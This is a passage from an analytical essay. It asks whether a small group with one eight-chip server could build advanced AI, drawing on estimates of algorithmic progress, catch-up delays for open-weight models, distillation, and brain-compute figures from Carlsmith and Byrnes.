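Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made an early attempt to measure how much language models improve for reasons other than compute. They collected more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term that makes each parameter and each token of training text count for more each year. This term accounts for any improvement in predicting text that a model's size and data don't explain. Economists estimate technical progress in much the same way, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. "Algorithmic progress" in such studies therefore includes any improvement other than more compute, such as cleaner training text.

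They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from a 5.3-fold to a 1.8-fold reduction each year. Over the whole period, efficiency improved about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for roughly 60% of the combined gain and algorithms for 40%.

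The main difficulty is that newer models were also bigger. If a method only works well in large models, a statistical fit can easily attribute an effect of size to the year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al.) considers this in an appendix, which tests whether the exponents of the scaling law changed over time and finds the effect negligible.

Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion by replacing components of a small modern language model with older ones and measuring how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The biggest gain came from switching from the LSTM, an older network that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, which can use all the earlier tokens at once and underlies nearly all current language models. Together, the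 changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

They then included published estimates for three things they had not tested: up to a factor of 3 for better data, 2 for mixture of experts (a design in which each token passes through only part of the network), and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. That brings the total to about 76, and 22,000 is 290 times as much.

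### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues think the missing factor comes from methods whose advantage increases with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer has a larger scaling exponent, so its advantage keeps growing with compute. They take 1.3×10^22 FLOP as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, and extrapolating to that budget gives a 352-fold gain from LSTMs to early transformers.

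Another gain came from correcting an error in the first scaling laws. Kaplan's team had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models and relatively little into more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally. Kaplan's team erred partly because its models were so small. The two approaches work about equally well at small scales, but at 2023 budgets the correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements together multiply the savings by 2.6, for a total factor of about 3,360. The two gains that grow with scale make up 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale.

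The transformer's advantage almost certainly increased over the range they tested. The 352-fold figure is much less certain, because it extends curves from small models across several orders of magnitude, and a modest error in the LSTM's exponent would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs. Even the total of 3,360 is smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain by a factor of 6.5.

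Gundlach and colleagues infer that larger developers gain more from algorithmic progress than smaller ones. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give for chips. But our group's server performs 10^16 FLOP in about two seconds, and in about a month it could complete a run of 1.3×10^22 FLOP and get the full benefit of both the transformer and the corrected recipe. So the server is large enough for the gains found by 2023, and the ten people would miss only those that appear somewhere between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP.

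Nobody outside the frontier developers knows how big those later gains are. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. He doubts that such effects distort a company's own estimates much. In another invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and the next year's with three times as much. It would measure an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold, compared with 2.5-fold if it had kept compute fixed. This is reassuring for a company that compares its own models from one year to the next, but not for the ten people, whose compute differs from a frontier run by a factor of hundreds.

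*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. In the conventional model, C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A tenfold better algorithm then raises capability tenfold, however much compute a developer has. At the other extreme, better algorithms raise capability only while T is larger than A. A developer that has reached that limit gains nothing from a new discovery until it buys more hardware. If the ten people were at the limit, stealing or rediscovering a frontier developer's methods would not help them. The paper argues that past progress favoured large scales enough to make the conventional model wrong, which still leaves a wide range of possibilities between the two extremes.

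Some improvements may even favour small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They tested the models mostly on multiple-choice questions. Newer text was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. Cleaner data may help small models more, because they have less capacity to spare for mediocre text. Anyone can also download the best public collections. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that data quality may account for most of the improvement that researchers usually credit to algorithms.

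But Patel and Han also think compute efficiency is the wrong way to judge the newer recipes. Larger training runs tend to break because gradients grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. Much research on models has gone into preventing such failures so that developers could use more compute. Any division of credit between compute and algorithms will list this work under "compute", although people had to invent it, and it does little for a developer with eight chips.

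### How fast efficiency improves

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and a different group of colleagues, returned to the question with a method that covers more than text prediction. AI tests go out of date quickly because models soon get nearly everything right, so old and new models have often not taken the same ones. The study links the tests through models that took several of them, and places every model's ability and every test's difficulty on a common scale. It then combines the scores with data on training compute to estimate the improvement that compute doesn't explain. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. The main estimate again assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale.

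*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure because it counts only models that reached a given capability with less compute than any before them. One reader objected that the result depends largely on a few models, notably Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any competent successor would look like a breakthrough.

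| Source | What it measures | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining with 10^19 FLOP, tested on questions | 2019–2025 | about 1.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, at budgets that grow over time | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, tested on text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Complete models on many tests | up to 2025 | about 6× |
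| MIRI | Least compute that reached a given level | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

Patel and Han calculated their yearly figure by multiplying their two factors and spreading the result over six years. They held compute fixed at a small scale and got the lowest number in the table. The two highest numbers come from studies of complete models and include gains from reinforcement learning. The numbers therefore differ partly because researchers measured different things, and a small developer should be wary of applying the sixfold figure to a small model.

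### Kaplan's statement

In December 2026, six years after publishing his scaling laws, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

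OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under a fixed scaling law, each fivefold increase in compute lowers the loss by about the same amount over a short range. If compute growing fivefold a year had caused the earlier decline, it would have had to grow nearly 80,000-fold a year to cause the later one. Better methods or better training text must explain much of the difference. A single jump to a much bigger model could explain some of it, and OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which may favor models trained on similar code. Radar Digital reports that progress on capability tests has not sped up as much.

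Kaplan was arguing against limits based on pretraining loss alone, and a company that says training compute matters less than people think may have self-interested reasons for saying so. But McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure carried a competitive disadvantage, IT之家 reports. He also supports lowering the regulatory threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

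Both camps can cite Kaplan. Those who think insight is the constraint can point out that Anthropic's better methods let it advance the frontier with less training compute than outsiders believed possible. The other camp can answer that Anthropic found those methods with the equivalent of more than a million H100s, most of which it used for research and development. These arguments are compatible. Kaplan compares what went into successive models at one company that always had plenty of compute for experiments, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen at a small developer without it.

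### From past credit to a small developer's chances

The split of credit between compute and algorithms also depends partly on how one counts. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold in small models to 352-fold at 2023 compute budgets. That 44-fold increase required both the transformer and a lot of compute, so one could credit it to either. The choice of baseline matters just as much. When Gundlach and colleagues compare ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers with LSTMs, efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

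The estimates are more useful for ruling out extreme views. If the 3,360-fold estimate is right, the run that takes our group's server a month would take about 280 years with the methods of 2012. Knowledge therefore matters a great deal even to someone with one server, and most of the knowledge behind that gain is public. But public methods give the ten people no advantage over a frontier developer. To gain one, they would need a secret method that also works well at small scale.

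We also can't tell from the credit given to algorithms who could have discovered them. The Google team that introduced the transformer in 2017 worked at one of the richest companies in the world. It trained the largest version in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, and the ten people have a much faster machine, but that time doesn't include the experiments that led to the design.

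## The case that small developers follow after a delay

The ten people learned most of what they know about training models from others, and they will probably learn the next good method the same way. Researchers publish ideas or take them to new employers, chips get cheaper, and some companies let anyone download their finished models. On the third view, a shortage of compute or insight therefore only delays a small developer. Our group will eventually be able to do whatever the frontier developers can do now, and the real constraint is how many years that takes.

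### Cheaper for everyone

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that classified a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that such a change has two effects. A given performance costs less, so more people can reach it, which they call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and this helps the people with the biggest budgets too. In symbols,

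p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money invested, f_h turns money into operations, f_a turns operations into performance, and p is the result. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. The i needed for a fixed p then falls, while the p available for a fixed i rises.

Suppose some useful ability appears once p passes a threshold. A frontier developer reaches it first, then a mid-sized company, and some years later an individual. By then the frontier developer has newer abilities that nobody else has, and these will reach the others in the same order.

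This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone learns of improvements at once. But the leaders' budgets have grown fastest, and they have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Both changes lengthen the delay. A performance ceiling shortens it, because the leaders stop improving while the others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits were more than 99% accurate by the early 2000s, so a bigger budget could not give anyone much of an advantage after that.

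### Does the gap close?

Few abilities have such an obvious ceiling, but diminishing returns might have a similar effect. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on a training run, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One spends the same amount every year. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from chips that give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from methods that become 2.8 times as efficient. Under a scaling law, the difference between their losses after t years is

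gap = 1,070 × (10^20)^(−0.155) × [(1.4 × 2.8)^(−0.155t) − (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^(−0.155t)]

Both terms in the square brackets shrink towards zero, so the gap eventually does too. The gap first grows to 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. In year ten the big spender pays about $340 million for its run, while the other developer still pays $1,000. In year twenty the big spender would have to pay $113 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. It would have to stop increasing its budget long before then, so the gap would close sooner.

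The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent from Kaplan's 2020 scaling laws, the gap keeps growing for about ten years. The argument also concerns models that learn to predict human text, which contains only so much to learn. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure about reinforcement learning, where a model can learn skills that no human text contains, and about contests in which a slightly stronger player nearly always wins. These are big exceptions, since developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning.

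A year later, the same group's *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without one, given some mild conditions on the curve, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm rises only from 3.8 to 4.1 between 10^20 and 10^26 FLOP, and hardly anything grows that slowly.

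The length of the tasks a model can complete has no upper limit. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and one mistake ruins the task, it succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/ε steps. A small developer's model that errs on 2% of steps can manage about 35 steps, and a frontier model that errs on 1% can manage about 69. If both become ten times as reliable, their error rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the small developer's model can manage about 350 steps and the frontier model about 690. Someone who checks the AI's work after every step would barely notice the difference, but someone who wants it to finish a long project alone would pay a lot for the better model.

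The case that small developers follow after a delay is strongest when the goal is fixed. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, however much stronger the programs on bigger machines have become. A small developer should likewise reach "advanced AI" eventually if the term means an AI that can do a particular list of jobs, but may fall further behind every year if it means an AI that can take on longer projects than anyone else's.

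### If only the first one counts

Some rewards go to whichever developer is ahead, even if its lead is very small. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster program takes the profit before the others can act. An early leader can also tie customers to its products and keep them after its technical advantage has gone. Convergence doesn't remove these advantages. Fogelson and colleagues note that the frontier model can remain slightly better the whole time the gap is shrinking towards zero.

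Self-improving AI makes the problem worse. Frontier developers have the best models and the most chips to run them on, so they can use more and better automated researchers. If public methods improve sixfold a year, and frontier developers double that pace and keep the results secret, their methods improve 36-fold a year. A thousandfold deficit in effective compute would then grow to 6,000-fold in one year. In Yudkowsky's scenario, where an AI's capabilities go from modest to overwhelming within weeks, even a developer four months behind would be far too late to compete.

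This objection is strong if the ten people want to win a race. It's weaker if the question is whether they could ever build advanced AI, because a group that does so five years late has still built it. Late arrivals also matter to people who worry about misuse. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first at a few large developers, whom governments can watch, and then to spread to many more people. Those developers could use the time in between to build defences with their stronger models, although this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

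### Turning a compute deficit into years

If methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years the same hardware does the work of g^t times as much. A developer with a deficit of D therefore reaches today's frontier after

t = ln D / ln g

years. With a thousandfold deficit and the sixfold yearly gain estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, t = ln 1,000 / ln 6 = 6.91 / 1.79, or about 3.9 years.

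| Compute deficit | Efficiency gain of 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 200,000-fold | 11.1 years | 6.8 years | 5.3 years |

The bottom row compares our group's server with OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Even that deficit means a delay of only five to eleven years, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the deficit. This is the best argument for the third view. Cheaper hardware shortens the delay slightly. If the group keeps replacing its chips and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, a thousandfold deficit takes 3.2 years to close instead of 3.9. But if the gain at small scale is only 1.9-fold a year, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, it takes almost eleven years.

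The leading developers also keep adding compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year and everyone shares the same sixfold annual gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 30-fold a year at the frontier but only sixfold at a small developer with fixed hardware. The small developer still reaches today's frontier in 3.9 years, but it then needs 1.9 years to match each further year of frontier growth. If frontier runs stop growing, as the size of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests they might, the delay stays at 3.9 years.

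To catch up immediately, a lone discoverer needs a secret lead worth the same 3.9 years of progress. Ten people would have to find, on their own, improvements worth as much as everything the rest of the field will discover in that time, and nobody else could know about them. The transformer would not have been enough, because its estimated advantage over the LSTM at 2023 budgets was 352-fold, or about 3.3 years of progress at the sixfold annual rate, and Google published it. Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to be a much bigger step than the transformer, so he could accept these figures and still expect the small group to succeed.

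If the whole method leaks to a frontier developer, the discoverers keep perhaps a few months' head start while the other company trains its own model. If only half of it leaks, giving the rival a 32-fold gain instead of a thousandfold one, the small group falls 1.9 years behind. Rivals might not need a leak. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. The discoverers would therefore risk being copied whenever they showed anyone what their AI could do.

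### How long the delay is now

Open-weight models give the best evidence, because anyone can test them. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one between January and May 2026. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if the closed model isn't significantly better, but if the open model has to score higher, the delay is six months. From 2023 to October 2025 the average was three months, so the delay has grown slightly at most.

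The delay is probably longer than four months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On problems from a mathematics contest, V4 Pro got 97% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100%. On a software engineering test that CAISI keeps secret, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers may tune their models for public tests, and a test on which every model gets nearly full marks can't show much of a gap. *How far behind are open models*, which used 17 tests, found a delay of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

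Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest frontier models at cybersecurity tasks. Shortly before that assessment, the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the delay in that field at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a delay of six to seven months.

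All these delays are shorter than the formula predicts. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, and the two scored 148 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6×10^25. At a sixfold yearly gain, an 11-fold compute deficit should have delayed Moonshot by about 16 months. Perhaps GPT-5 was inefficient, or the index overstates Kimi K2.5's ability. A developer who can study a stronger competitor and learn from its outputs also probably improves faster than the field as a whole.

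The companies behind these models are not small developers, although Epoch AI calls them "compute-poor" because they have about a tenth of a frontier developer's compute. Our group's server would need almost 40 years to repeat Kimi K2.5's training run, while a company with 17,400 H100s could do it in about a week if it knew how.

But the ten people can download the result. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that the real delay might be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests. A server with 640 gigabytes of memory can hold much bigger models. Downloading a model gives the group the model's abilities but not the means to train the next one, and it is possible only if the developer releases the parameters. Meta's chief executive, Mark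 Zuckerberg, called open models the path forward in 2024, but by early 2026 the company was reportedly preparing to keep its next one closed, at least at first. Alibaba, another important source of open models, has shown signs of releasing less.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known evidence that a small budget might be enough is DeepSeek's own figure for the cost of training V3, the model it released in December 2024. The company reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for about eight weeks.

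DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million figure for its training run left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out the price of the company's hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had servers worth around $1.6 billion. If all those chips were as fast as an H800, they could have completed the run in a little over two days. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what another developer would have to spend to match DeepSeek.

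The cost of the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 is a better guide to what a follower would spend than to what DeepSeek spent developing the model. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so a follower could skip many of the experiments that led to V3 and rent the chips for the final run. A start-up could raise that much money, but it would still need engineers who can keep 2,048 chips working together for two months. V3 is also free to download, so the start-up could get a model like it without training one.

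### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is known as distillation. This takes less compute because the developer can reuse what the stronger model has already learned. Epoch AI considered whether companies with a tenth of the compute could keep up by inventing better methods, by copying other people's or by distillation. Frontier developers can also invent and copy, and probably do both better. Only distillation clearly favours the company that is behind, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it.

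DeepSeek used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test, and a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 94.3%. One with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9%. On difficult science questions, however, the smallest model scored 33.8% against R1's 71.5%, so small models evidently can't gain all of a larger model's abilities this way.

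About four billion tokens of R1's output are enough for such training. A model with 32 billion parameters would need 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8×10^20 FLOP, which our group's server could do in two to four days. This method probably gives a small developer more capability for its compute than any other.

Frontier developers object when others train on the outputs of their closed models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. That is about 25 times the amount needed to distil R1. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this much data could noticeably improve a model, although Epoch AI describes the evidence on how much distillation helps as patchy.

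Distillation works only while someone else is ahead and lets others use their model. A frontier developer can keep its strongest model for itself or for chosen customers. The student model also needs its own reinforcement learning to become good at long tasks, since examples of a teacher's work can't fully replace trial and error.

### Borrowing the frontier

A small developer may not need to train anything if a frontier developer lets it use a model that isn't publicly available. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used such a model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

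PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running copies of a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. The proof checker Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, names one employee, David Turturean, as the system's developer. AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the formal proof and the first draft of the paper, which Turturean then reviewed. Four Stanford researchers who had settled a special case in August called the proof "a huge result".

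One person's software was therefore enough to get a major theorem out of a frontier model within days. That is encouraging for small groups with good ideas for using AI, but Anthropic had paid for the training. PSI also needed Anthropic's permission, which a group that wanted to build a competing AI might not get, since both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models for that purpose. Without access to Anthropic's model, PSI would have had to try the conjecture with a public model or wait for an open-weight one to become good enough.

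## How little compute could general intelligence need?

Any given ability must require some minimum amount of compute, however efficient methods become. If the minimum for human-level AI is more than eight H100s can deliver, the ten people can't build one on their own server, however good their insights or however long they wait. Nobody knows what that minimum is. The best clue is the human brain, which does everything a person can do on about 20 watts.

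### Counting the brain's operations

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since become Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, relied mainly on a count of the signals between brain cells. Neurons send out brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions known as synapses. Each arriving spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. A program that reproduced these effects could probably match the brain's abilities while leaving out most of the cells' chemistry. It would need

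FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so the synapses together receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. One FLOP is enough if a spike just adds a number to a running total, and the higher figure leaves room for complications. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks learning probably fits into the same range, but he is less sure of that.

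Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP per second is needed at under 10%. The ten people's server performs almost 5×10^15 FLOP per second at 30% of its rated speed, so it might be fast enough to run about five human-level AIs.

Other methods give even wider ranges. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, which takes about 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled that up to 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, and scaling up from neural networks that predict its output more accurately gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

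Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, used Carlsmith's formula with lower numbers: 10^14 synapses, about one spike every ten seconds, and one FLOP per spike. This gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and he treats 10^14 as a safe upper limit. He expects the real requirement to be lower, because programmers could copy what the brain computes without copying its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes guesses that such a shortcut for the brain would save a factor of about 100, a number he admits he doesn't justify. The analogy makes some saving plausible, but the calculator's shortcut is obvious because people designed calculators to do arithmetic, and nobody knows whether the brain's work has a similar shortcut.

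Opinions vary far beyond these two estimates. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3×10^17 FLOP per second. Yudkowsky had said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got general intelligence to run on a home computer from 1995.

### Memory, and whether chips suit the job

An AI also has to store what it has learned. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain holds less than 100 billion bits of learned information, or roughly 10 gigabytes, even though it has 100 trillion synapses. He guessed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and that it contained about a hundred times as much knowledge of language and facts as any person, which implies about one gigabyte for a person. Such knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex might hold 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second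 for 25 years would accumulate about 10 gigabytes, and he thought that rate was, if anything, high.

A reader then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes, or a trillion bits. He kept his headline estimate of a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, once the field had spent about three years improving a known method.

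The change probably matters more than he acknowledges. The RTX 4090 performs about 8×10^13 FLOP per second and has 24 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 1,000 gigabytes per second. It could hold ten gigabytes and read all of it a hundred times a second, but it could not hold a hundred gigabytes. The ten people's server, with 640 gigabytes, could hold either amount.

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, objected in the comments that graphics chips are bad at this kind of computation. They reach their rated speed only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. Brain activity is sparse, since most neurons are silent at any moment and most pairs of neurons have no connection, so most of the chip's multiplications would be by zero. Cannell estimated that running a brain model this way would take about 10^17 FLOP per second instead of 10^14.

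Memory traffic is a second problem. If every operation needs about one new byte from memory, the chip must read 10^14 bytes per second, a hundred times what an RTX 4090 can read. An H100 reads its memory a little over three times as fast as a 4090, so about thirty H100s would be enough. Cannell thinks compressing the stored knowledge wouldn't help, because compressed knowledge generally takes more computation to use.

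Byrnes replied that a program needn't imitate the brain neuron by neuron. For example, the cortex contains bundles of about 100 closely connected neurons, and a programmer might replace each bundle with one simple routine. He also doubted that the brain's bulky storage saves it much arithmetic. He estimated that GPT-3 needed about 3×10^11 FLOP for something like one thought, and that the brain's language areas need ten times as much. Cannell repeated the calculation with different assumptions and got roughly equal numbers for GPT-3 and the brain, but added that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the text. Both calculations treat one pass through a language model as one thought, which is a very loose comparison.

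Another commenter, a computer engineer, allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections. That takes 68 terabytes, over a hundred times the memory of the ten people's server, and the engineer guessed that suitable hardware would cost $50 million. Byrnes pointed out that existing programs handle language, speech and images with a tiny fraction of that memory. If Cannell or the engineer is right, the ten people can't run a human-level AI on their server, but a well-funded start-up could still run one.

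### A lifetime of learning

These figures are for running an AI. To estimate training, suppose the AI learns as a person does, from 30 years of experience at the brain's rate. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second the total is about 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a data-centre chip delivers 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is between 20% and 40% of an H100's rated speed, depending on the precision of the numbers. Training would then take about 80 years on one chip, or one year on 80 chips.

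| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | One chip | Eight chips | 17,400 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10 months | 5 weeks | 24 minutes |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 8 years | 1 year | 4 hours |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 80 years | 10 years | 40 hours |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 8,000 years | 1,000 years | 5½ months |

The ten people could train ten such AIs a year at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but would need a thousand years to train one at the top, where a single lifetime would take as much compute as a frontier training run. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on a number that experts can't estimate to within a factor of 10,000. Byrnes's later guess of 2×10^22 FLOP for training is close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

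The last column is optimistic, because an AI that finishes in 40 hours would have to learn more than 6,000 times as fast as a person. The developer would probably need to have many copies learn different things at once, then combine what they learned. Language models can learn from many texts in parallel, but nobody knows whether a brain-like method could do the same.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement is left. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, or under a hundred lifetimes of brain activity at 10^15 FLOP per second. If that estimate of the brain's speed is right, matching the brain's efficiency would cut training compute by a factor of a hundred at most. If the true figure is 10^13, the possible reduction is up to 10,000-fold, and at 10^17 there may be none. The comparison is crude, since these models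 know far more than any person and are worse at some things that people find easy.

All of this assumes that an AI can learn from as little experience as a human. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that training an AI takes several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year, apparently by extrapolating from language models. A year at 10^14 FLOP per second is 3×10^21 FLOP, and 300 million times that is about 10^30 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as a 10^26 FLOP training run. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference between humans and AI, except that different algorithms behave differently. Carl Shulman has suggested that a brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years, but that early humans died long before they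 could benefit from so much learning.

Carlsmith compares his method to planning a bridge by studying an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, although a better design might need fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, the builder also has to work out how many bricks would replace the steel. The brain proves that a physical system can be generally intelligent on 20 watts and a few decades of experience, but not that people can find the algorithm or that it would run efficiently on chips.

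### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Some very small programs have done surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, announced that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model had scored 41% on the first version of the test with 27 million parameters.

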